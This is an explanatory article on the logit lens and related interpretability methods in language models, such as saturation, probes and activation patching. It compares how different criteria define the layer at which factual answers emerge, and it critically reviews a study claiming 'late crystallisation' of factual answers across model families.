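# The logit lens and late-layer answer tokens: what they show about a language model's internal representations

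## What does the logit lens read from a language model?

The logit lens is a method for inspecting the intermediate layers of a language model. A language model predicts the next word by passing text through a series of layers, and normally only a final step after the last layer produces something a person can read. The logit lens applies that final step to the output of every layer, which gives a ranked list of candidate words for each one. Researchers use it to find the layer at which the correct answer to a question becomes a leading candidate. In many models that layer comes late, and researchers disagree about what this means.

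### How a transformer predicts a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Models split text differently, and a single word can take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for teaching these methods to beginners, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. Because an answer can span several tokens, anyone following it through the layers has to choose one. This answer token is usually the first token of the correct answer.

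The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. GPT-3 has 96 such layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small neural network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add their result to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

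h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, the value of the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is its value after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. The vector that the layers add to is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

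To make a prediction, the model first rescales its last hidden state to a standard size, a step called final normalisation. It then multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's row with the state is a number called the token's logit. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A token's rank is its place when all tokens are sorted by logit, with 1 the highest. The model makes a prediction at every position in the text, but only the one at the last position determines the next token. To write a longer reply, the model appends that token to the input and runs again.

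### The formula and a worked example

The logit lens applies the same two operations to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows what it computes at earlier layers. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the last hidden state equals h_ℓ, the state after layer ℓ, plus the additions of all later layers. The lens sets those additions to zero, so a reading at layer 12 is the output the model would produce if the later layers contributed nothing.

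In a simplified example, a model's hidden state has two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens. The state is (2, 1) in a middle layer and (1, 3) in the final layer. The example leaves out normalisation to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit in the middle | Rank in the middle | Logit at the end | Rank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
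| Paris | (0, 2) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| city | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each logit comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For "Paris", the logit is 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2 in the middle layer and 0 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 6 at the end. "Paris" moves from rank 3 to rank 1, and softmax gives it a probability of about 9% in the middle and 87% at the end. The layers in between must have added (−1, 2) to the state. Multiplying that addition by W_U gives the change in each token's logit, which is −2 for "the", +4 for "Paris" and +1 for "city".

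If normalisation only divided the state by its length, it would scale all three logits by the same factor, which would change the probabilities but not the ranks. Real normalisation layers do slightly more than that. Many descriptions of the method still omit them, including Barez and colleagues, who write the formula as W_U h_ℓ.

### Why the method can work, and what it assumes

Nobody trains the middle layers to produce readable predictions, but a reading there can still make sense because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a layer adds a vector that raises the logit of "Paris", that vector stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and applying W_U at any layer in between can detect it.

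This works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. The toy model's middle layer could hold all the information for the final answer but store the two numbers in the opposite order, as (3, 1) instead of (1, 3). The lens would then give logits of 6 for "the", 2 for "Paris" and 4 for "city", so "Paris" would rank last. If a later layer restored the order by adding (−2, 2), "Paris" would rank first, even though that layer had added no new information about the question.

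The lens can also miss information stored in dimensions that the unembedding matrix does not use. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding matrix is concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the others free for layers to pass information to one another. If the toy state had a third number and every row of W_U had a zero in the third place, the states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) would produce identical logits, although a later layer could act on the difference and change the answer.

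Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces some of this information into a readable form. Their theorem covers any feature that the model extracts with a linear map such as W_U. The map's output depends only on the state's component along a fixed vector, which is the same for every prompt, so the feature has to lie along the same direction (or small set of directions) wherever it occurs. To check this, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs a linearly readable structure appeared anyway, so a nonlinear output step permits other arrangements but doesn't require them.

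The theorem offers limited support for the logit lens, because W_U acts only on the last hidden state during an ordinary run. Later layers use their own matrices to read information from the residual stream at layer 12. That layer may well have a fixed direction for "Paris", but the direction could differ from the row for "Paris" in W_U.

### GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues write that, in this test, the distributions over tokens converged roughly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes a word of the right grammatical kind. By the middle of the model, GPT-2's final top token was often already among the top few candidates, and the remaining layers mostly reordered them. *Week 1*, a page from a Northeastern University course on interpretability,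 gives the example of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", where the successive readings are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet".

One of nostalgebraist's prompts behaved differently. It repeated an earlier phrase, so the correct next word was "plasma", which had appeared a few words before. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers. Missing knowledge cannot explain the delay, because the word was in the prompt. The model had evidently kept it somewhere and used it in the prediction only at the end.

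A year later, nostalgebraist extended the work in a notebook that included GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The lens extracted almost nothing useful from GPT-Neo. Running the model's last layer before decoding helped only partly. With that variant, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in the 2.7-billion-parameter version. They had similar trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and with the smallest version of Meta's OPT. In both, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word.

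GPT-Neo predicts text competently, so its middle layers must contribute to the prediction. The most likely problem is the assumption that those layers use the same coordinates as the final layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are further apart, often with a sharp change at the last layer. Later methods try to correct for this, including the tuned lens, which trains a translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, which uses a layer's average effect on later outputs. The plain logit lens makes no such correction, so a poor rank in a middle layer is weak evidence that the answer is absent.

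### Information a model holds and information it uses

A linear probe can help in judging a lens reading. It is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from hidden states. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses* that the main practical difference is that a probe needs labelled examples and separate training for every layer, whereas the logit lens reuses the model's own output step. But a probe can look for properties that correspond to no single token, and along directions that W_U ignores. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that a probe may fail even when the information is present, because it may be encoded nonlinearly. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

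Activation patching changes the model's computation instead of only observing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first and saves its internal states, then runs the second, overwriting one state with its saved counterpart before the remaining layers run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state contained something about the landmark that later layers use. Copying a state from a prompt that produces the wanted answer into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient for that answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, because if either of two components could produce the answer alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing.

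Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that marks the next word as a city name would behave the same way for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so patching would not detect it.

Lincroft and colleagues describe a case in which the lens and patching give different results. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens reading at the word "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Yet when they patched the same hidden state into the Colosseum prompt, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". They also warn of the opposite case, in which later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

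Researchers have used probes to measure more systematically the gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state into thousands of separate features. They compared the 200 features the probe weighted most with the 200 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", and found only 22 in common. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference shrank, with shared features flipping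 about 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The features the probe weighted most therefore had some effect on the answers, but they were a poor guide to what drove them.

How much the information in a model's internal representations affects its word predictions seems to depend on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method recovered relations between words and their broader categories in all four models tested. The directions it found influenced word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models but often weakly in Qwen3 14B.

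The layer where information becomes readable can also differ from the layer where it starts to affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. At the position from which the model gives its count, a probe could recover the number with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that position changed the output only in the final layers. At the positions of the objects, patching changed the output in the middle layers, where the probe did poorly, but not in the last layers, where the probe did well. This was one small model with artificial images, so the result doesn't show how common the mismatch is in language models.

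A logit lens reading can therefore have more than one explanation. If "Paris" enters the ten highest-ranked tokens only at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, the model may not have computed the answer before then. It may also have represented the answer by layer 15, but in coordinates that W_U does not match. Or the way models form token probabilities may keep common words such as "the" on top until late, whatever the earlier layers represent. Even an early appearance would not be enough to establish a stable concept of Paris, meaning an internal representation that recurs across prompts and wordings, that a general method can find, and that the model uses.

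## How is the layer at which an answer emerges defined?

Researchers use several criteria to define the emergence layer, the layer at which the answer token becomes a leading prediction. One criterion is that the token enters the top ten, as "Paris" did at layer 28 in the example above. Others require the token to reach rank 1 or to stay there, and some compare it only with the other options of a multiple-choice question. Two criteria applied to the same readings can give layers that are almost half the model's depth apart.

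### Five criteria

An invented answer token in a 32-layer model illustrates the differences. The logit lens gives it these ranks:

| Layers | 1–13 | 14–17 | 18–21 | 22–23 | 24–27 | 28–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 400 | 8 | 60 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Let r_ℓ be the token's rank at layer ℓ. The most permissive criterion takes the first layer at which the token is among the k highest-ranked:

first top-k layer = min{ℓ : r_ℓ ≤ k}

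With k = 10, the answer emerges at layer 14, or 44% of the model's depth, even though it drops to rank 60 four layers later. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) applies this criterion with the same k to five model families.

Setting k to 1 gives the first rank-1 layer, which is layer 22 here, or 69% of depth. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used this measure to study arithmetic in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Across 1,000 additions of two three-digit numbers, the token for the correct sum first reached rank 1 between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

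A stricter criterion, called saturation, requires the token to keep its place:

saturation layer = min{ℓ : r_m = 1 for every layer m ≥ ℓ}

This gives layer 28, or 88% of depth. Layers 22 and 23 don't count, because the token fell back to rank 3 at layer 24.

The other two criteria describe a whole set of questions. One averages the token's rank over all questions at each layer, written r̄_ℓ, and finds the layer where the average improves most:

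layer of steepest improvement = the ℓ that maximises r̄_ℓ₋₁ − r̄_ℓ

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applies this formula to multiple-choice questions and ranks only the four option labels against one another. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its text describes the largest decrease.) Ranking only four options makes the average easier to interpret. In a ranking of the full vocabulary, the invented token's move from 400 to 8 would count for 392 places and its final move from 3 to 1 for only two, so the average would mostly reflect tokens far from the top. The formula also returns a layer for any data, even if the ranks improve evenly throughout the model, so the size of the improvement matters as much as its position.

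The last criterion is accuracy among the listed options:

accuracy at layer ℓ = the share of questions whose correct option has the highest logit of all the options

This produces a curve, and the researcher looks for the layer where it rises clearly above chance, which is 25% with four options.

### Saturation events and the order in which tokens settle

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of saturation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, which studies how each MLP changes the ranking of tokens. In a saturation event, an MLP's output lifts the model's eventual prediction to rank 1, where it remains until the last layer. In their example, "dog" moves from rank 3 to rank 1. They contrasted this with elimination, in which the top token loses its place, as when "cow" falls from rank 1 to rank 5. A few strongly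 weighted MLP vectors pushed up the tokens that saturated, while the eliminated tokens received average scores close to zero. Tokens seem to lose first place mainly because others overtake them, so a fall in rank doesn't necessarily mean that the model lowered the token's logit.

Geva and colleagues also counted how often saturation occurred at each layer, using 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, 34% of predictions settled only at the last layer and 73% in the last six. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model with a vocabulary of whole words, 15% settled at the last layer and 26% in the first three. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may settle later because it spreads its computation over more layers, but the two models also differ in training data and vocabulary. They counted these events partly because a model could in principle save computation by stopping once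 its prediction had settled. A simple stopping rule skipped about 20% of WikiLM's layers and gave the full model's prediction 94% of the time.

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what the remaining layers do after saturation. They extended the definition to lower ranks, so that the k-th saturation layer is the one after which the token at rank k no longer changes. In 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five tokens of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, tended to settle in order of rank, starting with the first. In one case, "toy" settled at rank 1 in layer 44, "ball" at rank 2 in layer 45 and "ribbon" at rank 3 in layer 46. An image classifier showed the same order, as did a speech recogniser for its top three tokens.

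The top four tokens also tended to settle in order in a GPT2-XL with random weights. That model was untrained, so the order alone is not evidence of learned knowledge, and at least part of it comes from the architecture.

Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the order as a series of separate tasks, one for each rank. A classifier given a hidden state from the trained GPT2-XL identified which rank the model was settling with 91% accuracy, against 20% by chance. They also copied hidden states between two runs that predicted the same word but settled on it at different layers. A state taken at or after saturation in one run often made the other run saturate at the layer where they inserted it, while a state from before saturation almost never did. They describe this as a switch that moves the model on to the next task. But both runs predicted the same word, so a state copied at or after saturation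 already had that word at rank 1, and the result may only show that a settled prediction tends to stay settled.

Their sample also leaves out predictions that saturate late. They analysed only tokens that had saturated by 85% of the model's depth, so that enough layers remained for the lower ranks. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, the same rule would exclude about 64% of predictions. If GPT2-XL is similar, the ordering result describes a minority of its predictions.

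Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, still uses saturation, calling it the settling layer, and measured it in six open models with between 7 and 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the six models. These figures cover every token the models generated from nine prompts, including punctuation and repetition. In one run, the Llama model fell into a loop and produced only 45 different tokens in a text of 2,048. Answers to factual questions may therefore behave differently.

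The distance between two criteria can also be informative. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) measured the number of layers between the point where the correct token first reaches rank 1 and the point from which it stays there. For the invented token, this gap is 28 − 22 = 6 layers. When the task was to answer a question from a collection of documents, the gap was larger on average if the relevant document was in the middle of the collection than if it was at the beginning or end. The choice of criterion matters less for other purposes. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) recorded both the first and the last time a token crossed a given rank and found similar patterns.

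### Choices that change the result

Two studies can use the same criterion and still measure different things, because one tracks the correct answer and the other tracks the answer the model gives. Saturation is defined by the model's own prediction, so wrong answers have a saturation layer too. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses the same formula and also ignores correctness. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a layer as accurate if its top three tokens include the model's final top token. In both audio models tested, this accuracy approached 100% in the last layers. It necessarily reaches 100% at the last layer, because that layer's top token is the model's final top token.

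Gao and Yan instead follow the correct token, which can give a very different result from saturation. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. On stories that required ten steps of reasoning, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning had the correct word at rank 1 up to 50% of the time in its middle layers, but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. Saturation would give the layer from which the underscores stayed at rank 1 and miss the earlier correct readings. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues suspect that the model was partly reacting to the prompt, which lacked the chat format used in its training.

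Some studies avoid the problem by including only questions that the model answers correctly, since the two tokens are then the same. Gupta and colleagues did this for factual questions, partly because a model might continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world", which leaves no factual answer to track. Gao instead includes all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, whatever the model answers. The selection can affect the findings. Gupta and colleagues found that, among correct answers, the first token of a multi-token answer emerged later than a single-token answer. Among factual but wrong answers, which they identified with another language model, this difference disappeared on average.

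The layer at which a token emerges also depends on its position in the answer. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model, and found that in three-token answers the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model already has the beginning of the answer in its input. A study that follows only the first token therefore measures the part of a long answer that tends to emerge last. Determiners such as "the" are an exception, as they first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average. An answer that begins with "The" could therefore seem to emerge before the model has predicted the name that follows. Curth and colleagues avoided both problems by using only relations that fit in one token, which excluded in-laws.

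Researchers must also choose which tokens to compare the answer with. Suppose the invented token is the option letter "B", and the other three letters rank below 400 in the first 13 layers. "B" would then rank first among the options from layer 1, long before it entered the top ten of the full vocabulary. Curth and colleagues report accuracy both over the full vocabulary and among 14 family words. They also report the total probability of those 14 words at each layer. If that total is 0.1%, the order among the words has little bearing on what the model would output at that layer. In the pretrained models they tested, the total became high only from around two-thirds of the way through the layers.

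The number of candidate answers also affects comparisons between a lens and a probe. In Yan's addition study, a linear probe identified the sum almost perfectly from layer 19, four layers before the lens ranked any correct sum first. But the probe chose among a small range of sums, such as 500 to 509, while the lens ranked the correct token against the entire vocabulary. Part of the four-layer gap may come from the probe's easier choice.

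Ranks can also exaggerate small changes in probability. Suppose that at layer 22 the invented token has a probability of 21% and its two closest rivals have 20% each. If the token drops to 20% at layer 24 and the rivals rise to 21%, it falls to rank 3. That change of one percentage point is enough to move the saturation layer from 22 to 28. A large change in probability, however, may not affect the rank at all, since a token can stay at rank 1 while its probability rises from 5% to 95%.

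*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) avoids ranks by comparing each layer's whole probability distribution, p, with the final one, q. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here m is the average of the two distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence falls below a fixed threshold. In the study, the share of late-settling tokens in a text serves as a measure of reasoning effort. Near-ties have little effect on this measure, but it depends on the chosen threshold and also responds to probability changes among tokens unrelated to the answer.

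Finally, a study needs a rule for tokens that never meet its criterion. Gao records the last layer for them. *Darkness Visible* (2026), which measured when the correct next token first reached rank 1 in a 12-layer model, counts them separately. With the tuned lens, 3% of tokens first reached rank 1 at the last layer and 53% never reached it. Under Gao's rule, the last layer's share would have been 56%.

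In the same table, about 47% of tokens reached rank 1 at some layer, but the model's final accuracy was 39%, so about 8% of tokens were predicted correctly at some layer but not at the end. A count of first appearances includes those tokens as successes. An average emergence layer near the end of a model may also combine answers that appeared late with answers that never appeared, and separating them requires the counts for each layer.

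## How late do correct factual answers appear in different model families?

Gao's *MechLens* compares five model families and finds that the correct answer to a factual question often stays outside the ten highest-ranked tokens until the last layer. This happened for 27% of questions in Mistral-7B and 93% in Pythia-6.9B. Gupta and colleagues studied factual recall in the same Pythia model and found that single-token answers first appeared about halfway through the layers. Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from which questions each included and how Gao recorded answers that never appeared.

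### Results on TruthfulQA

For each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, Gao recorded the first layer at which the answer token ranked in the top ten, or the last layer if no earlier layer qualified.

| Model | Layers | Not in the top ten before the last layer | Mean emergence depth | Mean layer of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 96.2% | 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 97.7% | 22 |
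| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 97.5% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 95.8% | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 91.9% | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 82.3% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 37.3% | 91.0% | 24 |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures. In Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 answers emerge at layer 28. The average emergence layer for all 817 is 27.3, so the other 115 must average about 23.

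Gao calls the pattern late crystallisation and argues that factual knowledge becomes explicit abruptly at the end of the model. Gao takes the averages in the table, all above 80% of depth, as evidence that all five families share the pattern. But these averages depend mostly on how many answers were assigned the last layer's number. Mistral's average is about three layers earlier than Llama's, yet in both models the answers that appeared before the last layer did so around layer 23 or 24. Pythia has the largest share of late answers, and its remaining answers, to about 54 questions, appeared earlier than those of any other model.

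Gao links the differences between families to their attention mechanisms. Pythia and Gemma use standard attention. Qwen and Llama use a variant in which several attention heads share part of their computation, and Mistral adds a sliding window, which limits each layer to a recent stretch of text. Gao suggests that the window lets information move earlier, but describes this as only a correlation. The window is unlikely to be the cause here, because it changes the computation only when the text is longer than it. Mistral's window covers thousands of tokens, and TruthfulQA questions are short.

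Vocabulary size may contribute, because the answer token must outrank more tokens to reach the top ten when the vocabulary is larger. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) lists about 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B, 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 152,000 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the late shares of these models rise in the same order. Pythia is an exception, with only about 50,000 tokens but the highest late share.

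### Late answers and missing answers

Gao's late shares combine answers that appeared only at the last layer with answers that never appeared, but the models' accuracy gives some idea of how many may never have appeared. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22%, or about 181 questions, on MC1, a TruthfulQA score that counts a question as correct if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than every false one on the list. Even if all 181 were among the 702 questions with late answers, the model would have got the other 521 wrong, or about three in four.

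MC1 scores whole answers, so a model can choose wrongly even when the correct first token is in its final top ten. But a model that prefers a false answer may never rank the true answer's first token highly.

A model can also begin its reply with a word other than the answer, even when it can answer correctly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that base models, which have had no training in following instructions, often did this when the prompt contained no worked examples. They therefore put three examples in every prompt, and in all 13 models they tested, at least 94.7% of fully correct replies began with a token of the answer. They also split the prompt and answer into tokens together, because a word can have a different token when it follows a space. Gao reports no comparable check.

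Gao's pilot test of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation. The tuned model's late share was 37%, compared with 86% for the base model. Its remaining answers appeared at about layer 24 on average, one layer later than in the base model, whereas they should have appeared earlier if tuning had moved factual recall to earlier layers. Tuning may mainly have made the model more likely to begin with the expected token. The averages can't confirm this, because the tuned model's average includes many more answers.

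A smaller check by Gao may have the same problem. In 100 questions, the later tokens of an answer emerged on average within half a layer of the first token, whereas Gupta and colleagues found gaps of 7 and 15 layers in three-token answers. If most tokens in a sample receive the last layer's number, the averages for first and later tokens can differ only slightly.

As a control, Gao applied the measure to a task that needs no factual recall, labelling sentences as positive or negative, and compared the result with a sample of 200 factual questions. The late share was 0.5% for sentiment and 85% for facts in Qwen2.5-7B, and 2% and 27% in Mistral. Gao concludes that late emergence is specific to factual recall, although the shares in Llama were much closer, at 49.5% and 70%.

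Pythia and Gemma had late shares of 100% on the sentiment task. Gao reasonably leaves them out of this control comparison because neither can do the task without worked examples. But the measure gives its highest possible value when a model cannot do a task at all, which is a problem for the main result. Pythia and Gemma also have the highest late shares on TruthfulQA, and these may partly reflect questions they could not answer.

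The control also has only two possible answers, whereas a reply to a TruthfulQA question can begin with almost any word. A fairer control would use a non-factual task that every model performs well on and that has equally open answers.

### Checks on the result

Gao varied how highly the correct answer had to rank to count as having emerged. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that emerged late was 100% for the top 1, 92.9% for the top 5, 85.9% for the top 10, 72.7% for the top 50 and 64.7% for the top 100. Most answers emerged late under all five cutoffs, but the share varied widely among them.

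Across 817 questions, the first token of the correct answer never ranked first in Qwen before the last layer. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of predictions had already settled at rank 1 before the last layer. The models differ, but if Qwen had often output the correct token, that token would probably have reached rank 1 a layer or two early on at least a few questions. The absence of such cases suggests that the correct token was seldom Qwen's own prediction.

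Gao repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B with a tuned lens, trained on 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text, to test whether the logit lens had missed answers in earlier layers. The share of answers that appeared late was 85.7% with the tuned lens and 85.9% with the logit lens, so Gao concludes that the logit lens did not cause the result.

However, the two lenses gave the same emergence layer for only 74.9% of questions. That figure includes every answer that both recorded at the last layer, so at most 74.9% of answers were late with both. At least 11% must therefore have been late with the logit lens and early with the tuned lens, and nearly as many must have been the reverse. At most about 3% were early with both.

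The tuned lens's mean emergence layer of 25.1 also implies that its early answers appeared sooner, at about layer 8, compared with layer 23 for the logit lens. This may be partly because tuned-lens readings in early layers favour very common words, and some TruthfulQA answers begin with one. Although the two totals are nearly equal, most of the answers that either lens found early were found early by only one of them.

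Another experiment removed the final normalisation from Qwen2.5-7B, and the late share and the mean emergence layer stayed exactly the same. This result was almost certain, because dividing the hidden state by its size scales all logits equally and leaves their ranks unchanged. Gao nevertheless takes it as strong evidence that late emergence comes from the residual stream itself.

Only the other parts of normalisation, such as the learned weight for each dimension, can change the order. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study shows that these parts matter. It normalised the last hidden state twice by mistake, and the top token then matched the model's real output on between 16% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after a single normalisation. TransformerLens, the library that Gao used, merges the learned weights into the unembedding matrix by default.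 If it did so in Gao's experiment, the experiment removed only the division, which would explain why neither figure changed.

The effect of scaling the normalisation is harder to explain. Multiplying its output by 0.5 or 0.8 left the late share at 85.9%. Multiplying by 1.2 raised it to 87.6%, and by 1.5 to 95.7%. Gao describes normalisation as an amplifier of crystallisation, but multiplying by a positive number just before the unembedding matrix should not change any token's rank. The multiplier may have been applied elsewhere in the calculation. Numerical error could also explain the increase, because Gao ran the models in a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above 65,504, and only scaling up could push values past that limit.

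Scaling by 1.2 also raised the MC1 score from 21.8% to 24.4%. Scaling can in principle do this because it changes token probabilities, and so the total scores of answers with different lengths. The gain of 2.6 percentage points is smaller than the margin of about 3 points that Gao gives for scores on this test.

Gao also disabled attention heads one at a time at each answer's emergence layer, to see whether a few of them produced the effect. The resulting loss in rank was spread almost evenly across heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most influential tenth accounted for 7.3% of the total, compared with 7.1% if the spread were even. But for 86% of the questions the emergence layer was the last layer, so the test mostly measured how last-layer heads affect tokens that may never have emerged.

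In Qwen2.5-7B, answers in TruthfulQA's "Logical Falsehood" category emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while every answer in History, Psychology and Weather was recorded at layer 28. Gao interprets this as a spectrum from computable knowledge, which the model can work out, to memorised facts, and reports the same ordering in Llama and Mistral. However, a value of 28 for every answer in a category shows only that none entered the top ten early, which would also happen if the model did not know the answers or began its replies differently.

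Other results give the distinction little support. In Yan's study of addition, which a model must compute, the correct sum most often first reached rank 1 at layer 30 of 32, although rank 1 is a stricter criterion than the top ten. In Gao's own test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the late share was highest in science and mathematics, at 99.1%.

### Facts that the model recalls correctly

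Gupta and colleagues included only prompts that the model completed correctly, so every answer token reached rank 1 by the last layer. They drew the prompts from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For Pythia-6.9B, this left 1,397 single-token answers and the first tokens of 762 two- or three-token answers.

With the tuned lens, the single-token answers first appeared at about layer 15 of 32 on average, or 47% of the way through the model. The first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25, or 78%. In Llama3-8B, which also has 32 layers, single-token answers appeared at about layer 20 and the first token of longer answers at about layer 25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers take more layers because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow.

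The layer-25 figure is the better comparison with TruthfulQA, where most answers are phrases or sentences. It is still well before the average layer of 30.8 that Gao reports for the same Pythia model. Selecting correct answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different lenses, questions and prompts. However, the few Pythia answers that entered the top ten early in Gao's test did so at about layer 14, close to the layer 15 that Gupta and colleagues found for short answers, which suggests that selecting correct answers explains much of the difference.

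Including only correct answers also creates a bias. The facts that a 7-billion-parameter model completes correctly are likely to be common ones, which it may recall in earlier layers than obscure ones. TruthfulQA has the opposite bias because it focuses on misconceptions, so neither average describes factual knowledge in general.

Studies of known facts also differ on which model family reaches the answer later. In Gao's results, answers emerge later in Pythia than in Llama. For single-token answers, Gupta and colleagues found the reverse, with answers emerging about five layers later in Llama.

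*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) also reports a later rise in Llama. The researchers used prompts that stated a falsehood and then repeated the beginning of the sentence, as in "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They built the datasets from facts that each model completed correctly without the false statement, and they tracked the logits of the true and false answers through the layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first 17 or so layers had little effect on either logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 15 layers had practically no effect, the logits then rose slowly until layer 20, and the last layer added about half of the final logit.

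This jump at the last layer resembles late crystallisation, but it is a jump in logits rather than ranks. Dotsinski and colleagues' formula leaves out the final normalisation, so a logit can also grow because the whole hidden state becomes larger. The false statement also complicates the comparison, because Llama usually repeated the false answer and gave the true one for only 15% of prompts.

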